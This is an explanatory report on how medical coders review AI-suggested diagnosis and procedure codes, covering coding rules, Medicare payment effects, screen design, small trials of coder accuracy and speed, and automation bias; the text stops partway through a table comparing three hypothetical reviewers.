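# Human Review of AI-Suggested Medical Codes: Display Design, Coder Judgement and Compliance Risk

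## What do medical coders decide, and what does an AI coding tool show them?

Medical coders are trained to translate a patient's medical record into standard codes for diagnoses, procedures and services. In the United States, the codes go on the claim that a hospital or doctor sends to an insurer, and they largely determine what the insurer pays. Coders work for hospitals, physician groups, insurers and outside contractors. They work from what the clinicians wrote down, and most never meet the patient.

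The earliest attempts to automate medical coding date to around 1970, according to *Automated clinical coding* (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022). Today's products go through the notes from a visit or hospital stay and propose codes, and a coder accepts, changes or rejects each one. Some newer products send codes to billing without a coder reviewing the individual case.

If a tool suggests a diagnosis that the record does not justify and the coder accepts it, the insurer overpays, and whoever submitted the claim may have to repay the money, sometimes with penalties. If the tool misses a diagnosis and the coder does not look for it, the hospital loses payment it was entitled to and the claim understates how sick the patient was.

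Much of the money comes from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and doctors directly. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers a fixed amount per member, adjusted for how sick the member is. Diagnosis codes affect payment in both, but the calculations differ, so a code that changes nothing on a hospital's bill may be worth thousands of dollars to a Medicare Advantage insurer.

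### From the record to the claim

Medical coders mainly use three code sets. They use ICD-10-CM for diagnoses in every setting and ICD-10-PCS for procedures on hospital inpatients. CPT, or Current Procedural Terminology, belongs to the American Medical Association and covers the services of physicians and outpatient departments, such as an office visit or a chest X-ray. HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of Medicare's hospital payment rule by the Healthcare Financial Management Association, gives totals of 74,879 ICD-10-CM codes and 79,256 ICD-10-PCS codes from October 1, 2026. The fiscal year 2027 revision added 190 diagnosis codes and dropped 30.

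The CPT code on a doctor's claim sets the fee. For an office visit with an established patient, the doctor or the coder picks one of five levels based on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took, and higher levels pay more. The diagnosis codes on the same claim explain why the visit was necessary and usually don't affect the fee. But if the patient belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, those codes also go to Medicare and can raise its payments to the plan the following year. The diagnosis and procedure codes on an inpatient claim together set the hospital's payment.

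Dong and colleagues, who studied coding in the UK's National Health Service, describe the coder's task in four steps: analyse the record, locate candidate codes, assign them and verify them. American coders follow much the same steps. For diagnoses, federal law requires them to follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). A coder looks up the term in an alphabetic index, then checks the code in the full tabular list, which contains the notes on exclusions and required extra characters. Coders may not start from the tabular list, because doing so leads to errors.

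A suggestion tool reverses this order. The coder starts with a suggested code and then checks whether the record justifies it, so most of the job becomes verification. Dong and colleagues raise the possibility that coders will become "coding editors". A coder in Scotland handles about 60 cases a day, or one every seven or eight minutes, so if workloads elsewhere are similar, coders will have little time for this editing.

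### What makes a code supported

A code is supported if the medical record for the relevant visit or stay justifies it under the coding and payment rules. This is a narrower test than whether the patient has the disease. For example, a diabetes code can be unsupported for a visit even when everyone involved knows the patient has diabetes, because nobody dealt with it or wrote it down at that visit.

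Coders start from a statement by the provider, meaning the physician or other practitioner who is legally accountable for the diagnosis. CMS and NCHS treat that statement as sufficient. If the physician's assessment is pneumonia, the coder codes pneumonia, even if the chest X-ray looks unconvincing. An insurer or auditor may later dispute whether the patient met the clinical criteria for the disease, but the coder does not settle that dispute. If a hospital patient's blood sodium is well below normal, the coder may not add a diagnosis of low sodium unless the provider has indicated that the result was clinically significant. If the doctor ordered further tests or treated it, the coder can send the doctor a written question, known as a query, asking whether to add the diagnosis. Software that takes in laboratory results can easily propose a code at this point, when the right response is to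 query the doctor.

Coders can use notes by clinicians other than the provider only for certain details. They can take the stage of a pressure ulcer from a nurse's note and the body mass index from a dietitian's note, but the diagnosis of an ulcer or of obesity has to come from the provider. Whether a passage supports a suggested code therefore depends on who wrote it as well as what it contains.

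The condition also has to be relevant to the visit or stay. For a hospital inpatient, an additional diagnosis qualifies if it required clinical evaluation, treatment, a diagnostic procedure, a longer stay, or more nursing care or monitoring. For an outpatient, the condition has to exist at the time of the visit and require or affect the patient's care. Diseases that have resolved do not qualify. If a surgeon removed a patient's cancerous tumor years ago and the patient needs no further treatment for it, the coder uses the code for a history of cancer instead of the code for cancer. Old diagnoses often remain in problem lists and in text that clinicians copy from one note to the next, where a tool that matches words will find them.

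The rule for coding an uncertain diagnosis depends on the setting. If a physician writes "probable pneumonia" at the end of a hospital stay, the coder codes pneumonia as if it were established. After an office visit, the coder may not code pneumonia from the same words and instead reports the symptoms, such as cough or fever. An AI coding tool therefore needs the encounter type to interpret the phrase correctly.

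Sometimes no single passage supports the code. Under ICD-10-CM, coders treat certain pairs of conditions as related unless the provider has documented otherwise or another guideline requires an explicit link. For example, if a physician mentions diabetes on one page and chronic kidney disease on another without connecting them, the correct code is still the one for diabetes with chronic kidney disease. The support for that code is two passages and a coding convention, which is hard to show by highlighting one sentence.

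In an invented case that this section returns to later, a woman spends three days in hospital with pneumonia. On the first evening, an emergency physician writes "possible acute respiratory failure" and starts her on oxygen. Her own physician's later notes and the discharge summary list only pneumonia. The treatment would satisfy the test for an additional diagnosis. But the rule that lets a coder treat a "possible" condition as real applies only to diagnoses still listed as possible at discharge, and this one is not. The coder can query the patient's physician, but without an answer, the record does not support a code for respiratory failure.

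### How a code becomes money

For each Medicare Advantage member, CMS calculates a risk score from age, sex and recorded diagnoses, and multiplies the plan's base payment by it. This is risk adjustment. To get from diagnoses to a score, CMS sorts the codes that count into hierarchical condition categories (HCCs), each of which adds a set amount. Take a base payment of $1,000 a month for a member with a score of 1.0, and a diagnosis whose category adds 0.3. Both numbers are illustrative. With the diagnosis on file, the monthly payment is $1,300, and over a year the difference comes to

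$1,000 × 0.3 × 12 = $3,600.

Many diagnosis codes belong to no payment category and so add nothing to the payment. Two codes in the same category count once. If a member has codes for a milder and a more severe form of the same disease, only the severe one counts, which is what "hierarchical" refers to. One valid record during the year is enough to support a diagnosis, whichever eligible provider wrote it. An unsupported code from a March visit therefore costs Medicare nothing if a September visit supports the same diagnosis, but it costs the full $3,600 if no visit does. A reviewer who sees only the March note cannot tell which is the case.

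Traditional Medicare pays for a hospital stay by diagnosis-related group (DRG). According to CMS, the group depends on the principal diagnosis, any secondary diagnoses that count as complications, the procedures, and the patient's age, sex and discharge status. To set the payment, Medicare multiplies a national base rate by the DRG's weight, with adjustments for local wages and other factors. HFMA's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates* counts 772 DRGs in fiscal year 2026 and 768 in fiscal year 2027.

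Each secondary diagnosis is graded as a major complication or comorbidity (MCC), an ordinary complication or comorbidity (CC), or neither, in which case it has no effect on the DRG. A comorbidity is a disease that the patient has alongside the main one. The table shows the three DRGs for simple pneumonia. The weights are CMS's final ones for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026, as listed in Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* pricing sheet. The Illinois Health and Hospital Association's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary* gives the base rate for operating costs in fiscal year 2026 as $6,752.61.

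| DRG | Secondary diagnoses on the claim | Weight | Payment before adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | No CC or MCC | 0.6285 | $4,244 |
| 194 | At least one CC, no MCC | 0.8059 | $5,442 |
| 193 | At least one MCC | 1.3144 | $8,876 |

Acute respiratory failure is an MCC. If the woman in the example has no other complication, adding that code moves her stay from DRG 195 to DRG 193 and more than doubles the payment, raising it by $4,632. Medicare also pays a smaller amount per stay for capital costs, which is multiplied by the weight too. Including this amount brings the difference to about $4,990. The weights for heart failure rise in similar steps, from 0.5660 to 0.8490 to 1.2838.

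CMS recalculates the weights every year, so the exact figures for stays since October 1, 2026 are different. The difference is probably small, because the base rate rose by about 1.4 percent and CMS does not let any weight fall by more than 10 percent in a year. CMS bases the new weights on hospitals' claims from two years earlier, about 7 million for fiscal year 2027 according to HFMA. What coders put on claims now will therefore affect later weights, which comes up in the dispute over why hospital patients look sicker on paper than they used to.

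The $4,632 depends on the whole claim, not just the respiratory failure code. One MCC is enough to reach the top level, so if the woman already had another on her claim, the code would add nothing. Some secondary diagnoses do not count with certain principal diagnoses, and CMS publishes a complete list of these exclusions with the yearly rule. Some DRGs have no levels at all. Syncope and collapse, DRG 312, had a weight of 0.8716 in fiscal year 2026 regardless of the patient's other diagnoses. The same coding mistake can therefore cost thousands of dollars on one claim and nothing on another, and the coder needs to see the other codes on the claim to tell the difference.

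### What the software does with a record

The first job is to collect the documents and get usable text out of them. This is hard because clinicians write in abbreviations, use a question mark to mean "possibly", and leave documents incomplete or missing. Dong and colleagues put the average discharge summary in one widely used American research collection at about 1,500 words, and a coder is supposed to consider other documents as well.

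The software then looks for candidate conditions. It has to separate a disease the patient has from one the doctor has ruled out, one that runs in the family, and one that is over. Next it maps each candidate to a code, and developers have used several methods for this:

- Hand-written rules match set phrases to codes. They are usually right when they fire, but they miss a lot, and extending them to tens of thousands of codes takes a great deal of labor.
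- A classifier learns from past records and the codes that people gave them, and produces a number for every code it knows. Developers do not need to write rules for it, but it learns the habits of past coders along with their skill, and it is weak on rare codes. In the collection that Dong and colleagues discuss, more than half of the possible codes never appeared in the training data.
- An extraction system finds the phrase that names a disease and links it to an entry in a medical vocabulary and so to a code. The phrase is then available to show to the coder.
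- A large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, can take in the record together with the code definitions and write out a list of codes with the passages that back them. This helps with rare and newly created codes, since the model can work from the definition where past examples are lacking.

Products can combine learned models with explicit coding rules. Dong and colleagues argued for this in 2022, reasoning that a model trained only on past records has no representation of the coding guidelines. Their accuracy figures for the models of that time are now out of date, but the argument still applies to any tool that learns from old claims. If coders at a hospital used to report resolved cancers as current, a model trained on their claims will learn to do the same.

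The software scores each candidate code, ranks the candidates, and drops those below a cutoff that someone has chosen. A higher cutoff gives the coder fewer wrong suggestions to reject but omits more codes that belong on the claim.

Last comes routing. In computer-assisted coding, every case goes to a coder. In autonomous coding, the software assigns the codes and sends the claim to billing without anyone reviewing that case. The same underlying model can serve for both, and an organization can mix them, for instance by letting routine X-ray claims go straight through and sending surgery to coders. (Dong and colleagues use the words a little differently and class automated coding as a branch of computer-assisted coding.)

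A common way to decide which cases skip review is to require a high score on every code, but the chance that a whole claim is right is lower than the individual scores suggest. If each code has a 98 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, a claim with ten codes has about an 82 percent chance (0.98^10) of being entirely right. Errors in real records probably cluster, which would make the share of fully correct claims somewhat higher. Sorting by score also changes coders' work, because the easy cases skip review and the remaining ones are more often difficult or badly documented.

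### When the review takes place

Review can happen before the patient's visit, after care but before billing, or long after billing, and the reviewer has different powers at each stage.

Before a visit, software can search a patient's old records and list conditions for the physician to consider at the appointment. A coder or nurse may check the list first. A code for a listed condition is supported only if the provider addresses the condition at the visit and documents it. The physician's judgement matters most at this stage, and the physician sees a prompt about a patient rather than a claim.

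Coders usually review codes before billing, as in the pneumonia example. At that point the record is finished, the doctor still remembers the patient and can answer a query, and correcting a mistake takes some time but requires no repayment. Hospitals often start earlier by having documentation specialists, many of them nurses, review the record during the patient's stay and ask doctors to clarify vague entries.

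Medicare Advantage insurers also review charts long after the visit, themselves or through contractors, to find diagnoses that nobody reported at the time. By then the record is largely fixed. The reviewer may find missing codes, but may also find that the record doesn't support codes already reported to Medicare. A one-way chart review acts only on the missing codes, a practice that federal auditors and prosecutors have challenged. A tool for one-way review only has to search for new codes, while a tool for two-way review also has to display the codes already submitted and test each against the record.

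### What is on the coder's screen

Products differ, and few screens will have everything in the table below, but these are the parts that can influence a coder's decision.

| Part of the screen | What the coder sees | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Suggested codes in order, by score or by some other measure such as payment | Saves searching, and puts the codes that deserve attention near the top |
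| Pre-ticked codes | Suggestions that the software has already selected | Saves a click on routine codes, since the coder acts only to remove one |
| Confidence score | A percentage, a color, or a label such as "high" | Helps the coder decide which suggestions need a closer look |
| Highlighted text | The passage behind a suggestion, ideally with the note, its date and its author | Lets the coder check the suggestion against the record quickly |
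| Payment effect | The DRG or HCC that results from a code, sometimes in dollars | Identifies the codes on which the payment depends |
| Accept and reject buttons | Controls for each code, sometimes with a menu of reasons | Records the coder's decision |
| Work queue | The list of cases waiting for review, in some order of priority | Distributes the work, and determines which cases a person sees at all |

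A code's provenance is the link from the code to the note, date, author and passage behind it. An override is a coder's decision to reject or change a suggestion.

Suppose the woman with pneumonia appears on such a screen. Acute respiratory failure is at the top of the list, already ticked, with a score of 91 percent. The emergency physician's words are highlighted in yellow next to a payment figure of $4,632. All of this could be accurate. A physician wrote those words in the record, the payment calculation is right, and perhaps 91 percent of similar suggestions turn out to be correct. The code is still unsupported because the discharge summary doesn't mention respiratory failure, and the software can't highlight an omission. To catch the error, the coder has to leave the highlighted passage and open another document, with several minutes for each case and the code already ticked.

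A diagnosis that the software missed is also hard to catch, because it has no row on the screen. The coder can find it only by reading the record much as they would without the tool. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or the lack of one, instead of checking the evidence.

The payment figure is the oddest item on the list because it has no bearing on whether a code is supported. A reasonable argument for showing it is that reviewers with limited time should look hardest at the codes that affect payment most. The argument against is that a coder who sees $4,632 beside a code can also tell which answer the employer would prefer. Much depends on who sees the figure and when. For example, a work queue can send high-value cases to an experienced coder without showing a dollar amount beside the code.

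An AI coding tool can log which suggestions a coder accepted, how quickly, and whether the coder opened the source note first. Managers can use the log to measure productivity or find where the software makes mistakes, and it may be used as evidence if a claim leads to a legal dispute.

In 2022, Dong and colleagues listed the design of this screen among the field's open problems. They asked how to present suggestions so that coders could easily disregard the wrong ones and make good use of the right ones, and whether coders would trust such a system.

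### How widely coders use these tools, and how accurate the tools are

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs and advises Congress, reviewed the technology in July 2026 in a two-page briefing rather than an audit. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) describes tools that suggest codes for coders to review as "already in widespread use". It treats autonomous coding as a newer development that could make coders faster or replace them.

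It seems safe to conclude that many coders now work from AI suggestions, but neither GAO nor the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, gives the proportion. GAO cites American Medical Association surveys in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026. The surveys covered clinicians, not coders, and the question combined coding with AI scribes, which draft the visit note from a recording of the conversation. A hospital's coders could use a suggestion tool on every case without any of its doctors being counted in the 28 percent. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), the report of a workshop with hospital, insurance and technology executives, goes further and calls scribes and automated coding tools standard across health systems. It bases this on a survey of large health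 systems, all of which had adopted some AI for clinical documentation. That is strong evidence about scribes at big institutions but weak evidence about coding tools or small hospitals.

Accuracy is even less certain. GAO found few independent studies of how accurate scribes and coding tools are, and warned that mistakes could lead insurers to pay providers too much or too little. The only accuracy figure in its briefing comes from a developer, which reported more than 95 percent accuracy at a health system with five hospitals, along with savings of over $1 million a year in emergency department coding costs. GAO does not specify what the 95 percent counts. If it counts individual codes, only about 60 percent of ten-code records would be entirely correct, by the same arithmetic as before. If it counts whole records, the tool is far more accurate than that. A single percentage also does not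 separate codes the software wrongly added, which produce overpayments, from codes it missed, which produce lost revenue. The accuracy of the final claim also depends on the errors the coder catches and the new ones the coder makes while reviewing the suggestions, so it cannot be determined from a figure for the software alone.

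## Do coders work better when they see AI suggestions?

Coders probably work faster with AI suggestions, at least on long records, and may be somewhat more accurate. The evidence comes mainly from four small studies, in which 42 people in total coded records with suggestions, without them, or both. None of the four was done in the United States, and no published trial seems to have compared American coders with and without a current language model.

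The earliest of the four studies, *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), tested eight coders at a hospital in Taiwan. *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a Chinese system called CliniCoCo. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) trialled a tool called Easy-ICD in Norway and Sweden. The newest and largest study, *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026), was a trial during normal work at another Taiwanese hospital.

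| Study | People | Records | Time with suggestions | Accuracy with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2021 | 8 hospital coders | 60 discharge notes | No change (median 5 min 43 s, against 5 min 39 s without) | Median F1 score 0.922, against 0.832 without |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 9 coders, including interns | 10 hospital records | 30 to 40 percent less | Higher at every level of experience |
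| Chomutare and colleagues, 2025 | 15 coders, nurses and doctors | 20 discharge summaries, coded 300 times in all | 46 percent less on long notes, no clear change on short ones | 67 percent against 62 on long notes, 70 against 60 on short ones, neither statistically significant |
| Dai and colleagues, 2026 | 10 certified coders | 10,688 discharge summaries | Less with each of three AI models | No comparison |

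The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of assigned codes that are correct) and recall (the share of correct codes that the coder assigned).

### How much time do suggestions save?

In the Easy-ICD trial, participants coded 20 Swedish discharge summaries from a gastrointestinal department online in one sitting. The first ten averaged about 300 words, and the last ten were roughly half that length. Each participant had the tool for one set and not for the other. With the tool, the screen listed five to seven suggested codes, and the participant picked one or more. The trial's protocol, *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding* (Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2024), also describes a color-coded explanation of the suggestions and a box for rating them. Both versions of the screen let participants search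 for codes.

The median time for a long note was 270 seconds without the tool and 121.5 seconds with it. The 46 percent figure comes from a statistical estimate of the typical difference, which was 123 seconds. On short notes, participants with the tool were a little slower, at 119 seconds against 101.5, but this could easily be chance.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because each is between different people. Six of the nine participants who coded the long notes without the tool were Norwegian, while five of the six who coded them with the tool were Swedish. Norwegians can generally read Swedish, but probably not as fast as Swedes can. The mostly Swedish group was also faster on the short notes, when it no longer had the tool.

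A rough calculation from the four medians can separate the tool from the group. With the tool, coding a long note took 0.45 times as long as without it, and coding a short note took 1.17 times as long. The difference between the groups pushes the first ratio down and the second one up by the same factor, so it cancels when the two are multiplied:

√(0.45 × 1.17) ≈ 0.73.

On this estimate, Easy-ICD saves about 27 percent of coding time, and the mostly Swedish group is about 38 percent faster than the other group with or without the tool. The calculation assumes that the tool saves the same proportion of time on long and short notes, which may be wrong. Chomutare and colleagues expected it to help more on long notes, but that explanation can't be distinguished from a difference in reading speed using their data.

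In their protocol, Chomutare and colleagues planned a better study than the one they ran, with up to 30 people and a comparison of each person's results with and without the tool. Recruitment was slow, apparently in part because coders worried about their jobs or saw the study as a test of their performance, and the money ran out after 17 people had enrolled. The final analysis treats the ten notes each person coded as independent observations, which makes the result for long notes look more certain than it is.

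Dai and colleagues tested coders in conditions closer to real work. For 13 weeks in late 2024, coders at Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital rotated weekly between manual coding and three AI models. They knew whether they had AI help but not which model it came from. They had used the same interface for manual entry since February 2023, so they weren't learning a new screen during the trial. On average, they finished faster with each model than without AI. *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the hospital's system, which displayed the predicted codes with confidence figures and keywords from the record.

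The rotation should have spread the four conditions evenly over the trial, with AI suggestions on about three quarters of the summaries each month. The actual share was 37 percent in October, 80 percent in November and 91 percent in December. Manual coding was therefore concentrated in the early weeks, so if coders sped up for some other reason, such as easier cases toward the end of the year, the improvement would look like an effect of the AI. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis did not adjust for the week. The trial also ended early because Taiwan switched to a new version of the diagnosis codes.

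The accuracy of the suggestions is another reason for caution about the time savings. The researchers scored each type of model on the summaries from the trial, and the F1 scores were about 0.75 for BioMistral, 0.53 for PubMedGPT-2 and 0.22 for an older design called a hierarchical attention network. Coders saved the most time with PubMedGPT-2, and even with the hierarchical attention network they were faster than when coding manually. It is hard to see how a list that is mostly wrong could save a careful coder much time. Perhaps the saving had little to do with the suggestions, or perhaps coders read less of the record when a list was already on the screen, but we can't tell which from the times alone.

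The coders in the 2021 study saved no time overall. Five of the eight were faster with suggestions and three were slower. Chen and colleagues thought the coders might have been unused to the system, or that the cases were too simple. The second explanation seems likely, since coders took under six minutes for a typical case in the experiment but 20 to 40 minutes in their normal work. In the CliniCoCo study, suggestions cut the time per case from roughly 17 minutes by hand to 10 to 12 minutes. These results, and the lack of a benefit on Easy-ICD's short notes, suggest that the tools save time mainly when there is a lot to read. American inpatient records are often much longer than any of the notes in the Easy-ICD trial, so the savings could be larger there, although checking a suggestion against a long record also takes longer.

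### Do coders make fewer mistakes?

The largest measured improvement with a simple list of suggestions comes from a 2021 study. Nine coders took part, and the most experienced one wrote the reference answers. The other eight worked in pairs. Each pair first coded ten records without help, then five different records with a list of the model's predicted codes. The researchers assigned the records at random, but every pair had the suggestions second. Practice or easier records could account for some of the improvement.

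Six of the eight coders scored higher with suggestions. One went from 0.652 to 0.892 and another from 0.766 to 0.978. The other two fell slightly, from 0.980 to 0.951 and from 0.848 to 0.827. With so few records per person, some of these changes would probably have happened without the tool, because people with an unusually high or low first score tend to score closer to their average the next time.

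The software is long obsolete, but the study is still relevant because coders seem to have improved with help from a tool that was less accurate than they were. The model's F1 score for diagnoses was 0.715 on notes from the hospital that supplied its training data, while the coders scored 0.832 without it. A less accurate tool can still help if it suggests codes that coders would have missed and they reject most of the wrong suggestions.

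In the Easy-ICD trial, the accuracy results, though not statistically significant, are in some ways more convincing than the time results. Participants with the tool were more accurate on both the long and the short notes, and a different group used it for each. Over both sets, participants were right on 103 of 150 notes with the tool and 92 of 150 without it, a difference of about seven percentage points that could still be due to chance. For the long notes alone, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 11 points worse with the tool to about 20 points better.

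In that trial, one senior Swedish coder set the reference codes and could discuss difficult cases with a Norwegian colleague. In the protocol, Chomutare and colleagues had described two coders who reviewed the notes independently and then settled their differences. Participants agreed with the single coder on only about two thirds of the notes, so some of the "errors" are probably reasonable disagreements. The task was also much narrower than ordinary coding. The tool was trained on only 415 codes, all for digestive diseases, whereas ICD-10-CM has almost 75,000, and the researchers asked participants to use codes from the digestive disease chapter wherever possible.

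CliniCoCo gives coders more control over the suggestions than the other tools do. They can adjust the list's cutoff score with a slider. A heatmap highlights the words in the record that contributed most to a suggestion, and another panel shows similar past records with the codes that experts gave them. In interviews, coders tended to prefer a lower cutoff, which gives a longer list. Gao and colleagues suspect this was because the coders did not fully trust the system and wanted to spend less time searching for codes themselves.

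To test this design, the researchers divided nine people from a hospital in Jiangsu Province among three conditions: the full system, a plain list of predicted codes, and manual coding. Each group had a mix of experience, from interns to coders with more than five years in the job. All nine coded the same ten records, taken from a dataset in which the researchers had deliberately altered about 30 percent of the doctors' listed diagnoses by making them too vague, replacing them with wrong ones or deleting them.

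Coders with the plain list had higher precision and recall than those working manually. Coders with the full system did better still, but took slightly longer than those with the plain list. The full system also helped coders correct the planted mistakes, and they fixed about three times as many of the deleted diagnoses as the manual coders did. American coders would often have to query the doctor before making such corrections.

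These are big effects, but the study had only nine people across three conditions and three levels of experience, an average of one person per combination. Gao and colleagues report that senior coders' F1 scores can rise from 0.72 to more than 0.93. Each person worked in only one condition, so these figures compare seniors who used the system with seniors who didn't. The gap may simply reflect a difference in the coders' ability.

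It is also unclear which coders gain the most. In the CliniCoCo study, interns improved the most, with recall and precision each about 0.25 higher than for interns who coded manually. Yet interns with the full system did worse than the model alone. They must have rejected correct suggestions, accepted wrong ones, or added mistakes of their own. The experienced coders did better than the model. In the Kaohsiung trial, coders with less than ten years' experience were less satisfied with the AI than their senior colleagues, the opposite of what Dai and colleagues had expected. One possible reason is that an experienced coder can tell at a glance whether a suggestion is plausible, while a newer coder has to work it out.

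The Kaohsiung trial adds little evidence on accuracy. Dai and colleagues write that accuracy did not fall with AI, but the article does not compare the coders' accuracy with and without it. The researchers also seem to have scored the models against the coders' final codes. If so, a wrong suggestion that a coder accepted would count as correct for both the model and the coder.

### What do the averages leave out?

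Average accuracy doesn't measure how often a wrong suggestion replaced a right judgement. Suppose coders get 80 of 100 codes right on their own and 86 right with a tool. The tool may have led them to fix six mistakes and make no new ones, or to fix 16 and make ten new ones. The second case is much worse for compliance, because some of the ten new mistakes could be unsupported codes that the hospital has billed for, and finding a missed code on one patient's claim does not cancel an unsupported code on another's.

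To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know what the same coder would have decided without the suggestion. They could ask coders to decide before seeing the list, or at least report what happened each time the list was wrong. Easy-ICD logged whether participants accepted, changed or ignored its suggestions, and Chomutare and colleagues planned in their protocol to examine how often participants adopted wrong ones. The published trial does not include that analysis, so evidence on reliance has to come from other experiments.

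Without such data, people who model the benefits of review have to make assumptions. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, simulated a hospital where human reviewers check the 20 percent of stays with the most revenue at risk. A revenue-weighted measure of coding error fell by 43 percent if the reviewers fixed every AI mistake, and by 30 percent if they missed 30 percent of the mistakes. The simulated reviewers never changed a right code to a wrong one, as real reviewers sometimes will, and the researchers expect such errors to reduce the benefit further.

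We also can't tell from these studies which part of the screen makes the difference. Easy-ICD's users had both suggestions and a color-coded explanation, while the control group had neither. CliniCoCo's full system differed from the plain list in its slider, heatmap and similar records all at once. The plain version also seems to have lacked the full system's training improvements, in which case its suggestions were probably worse. In Kaohsiung, the hierarchical attention network highlighted key terms in the record but was also the least accurate model, so we can't conclude much about highlighting from coders' low ratings of it.

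These models are all weak by current standards. The first three studies used versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. BioMistral has 7 billion parameters, and the Kaohsiung team chose it partly because a hospital could run it on its own computers. A current model should suggest fewer wrong codes, which would probably make the final codes more accurate on average, but coders who rarely see a mistake may check less carefully.

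None of the four studies measured the effect on payment. An F1 score weights every code equally, regardless of its effect on payment. Chen, Hsu and Chen deleted one secondary diagnosis at a time from records of American hospital stays and reran Medicare's grouping software to see whether the DRG changed. They tested 20 diagnoses that tend to appear on expensive stays, and deleting 14 of them never changed the DRG. Deleting acute kidney failure changed it in 3.6 percent of 2,988 stays. A tool could therefore raise coders' accuracy by several points and barely affect the hospital's bills.

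## When the AI suggests a wrong code, do reviewers catch it?

Reviewers often miss wrong suggestions, but nobody knows how often medical coders do. In experiments with clinicians, wrong AI advice led to a wrong decision between about a tenth and well over half of the time. No published experiment seems to have given coders deliberately wrong AI codes. The CliniCoCo study planted mistakes in the doctors' diagnoses, not in the software's suggestions.

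### What counts as automation bias

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of mistake that automation bias produces, commission errors and omission errors. In coding, a commission error is accepting a suggested code that the record doesn't support, and an omission error is leaving out a supported code because the software didn't suggest it.

A coder who accepts acute respiratory failure for the woman with pneumonia makes a commission error. Suppose her discharge summary also lists an acute kidney injury that her doctors treated, but the software misses it. A coder who reads only the suggestions will make an omission error on the same claim.

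Coders also miss codes when they work without software. Dong and colleagues describe coding in Scotland as very accurate, yet under-coding affects around 20 percent of common conditions there. Automation bias refers only to the additional misses that come from relying on the list.

Anchoring is a related tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information. A coder who anchors may check the evidence properly and still end up too close to the suggestion. Suppose a coder would choose level 3 of the five levels for an office visit, sees a suggestion of level 5, rereads the note and settles on level 4. Researchers call the size of this pull the weight of advice. It is the distance the person moved, divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice:

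(4 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0.5.

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30 percent of the way toward outside advice, when moving 50 percent would generally be rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of their own estimate. Some movement toward a good tool's advice is therefore an improvement. Anchoring also matters less for most diagnosis codes, because the code is either on the claim or not.

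A coder who accepts a suggested code quickly isn't necessarily biased, because it's reasonable to spend little time on a routine code that the tool almost always gets right. Quick acceptance becomes unreasonable when the tool often gets that type of code wrong, or when another page of the record contradicts the code.

### How to measure reliance

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas for two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. In words, they are:

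- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share where the person ended up right.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share where the person stayed right.

Both measures should be close to 100 percent. A reviewer who follows every suggestion scores 100 percent on the first and zero on the second, and a reviewer who ignores the software scores the reverse.

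Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's choice and its sources. Average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Physicians who were wrong at first when the AI was right corrected their answer in 110 of 171 cases, a relative AI reliance of 64.3 percent. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases, or 64.6 percent. The AI's mistakes were its own rather than planted, which is more realistic but left only 48 cases in which a physician with the right answer saw a wrong one from the AI.

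Both measures require the coder's own answer from before the suggestion appears. A coding log that records only acceptances and rejections can't show whether a coder who accepted an unsupported code followed the software or independently misread the record in the same way.

People asked to give an answer before seeing the AI's suggestions may defend that answer more than they would at work, where the suggestions come first. Researchers can avoid this by having people code the same cases twice, weeks apart, or by comparing randomly assigned groups, though comparing groups gives only an average effect.

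*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the research, also finds little agreement on whether these measures work equally well in every field. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object that focusing on such measures overlooks useful ways clinicians work with AI. In medical coding, for example, a coder who queries the doctor about a doubtful suggestion has neither followed nor rejected it, and a query may be the best response available.

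### An example with 1,000 suggestions

In a hypothetical example, the software makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. It also misses 80 codes that the same records support.

Reviewer A accepts every correct suggestion and catches 65 of the wrong ones, but rarely looks beyond the list and finds only 10 of the missing codes. Reviewer B also accepts every correct suggestion but catches only 35 of the wrong ones. B works in a department that rewards finding missed diagnoses, and finds 50 of the missing codes. Reviewer C catches no wrong suggestions, wrongly rejects 65 correct ones, and adds no missing codes.

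| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
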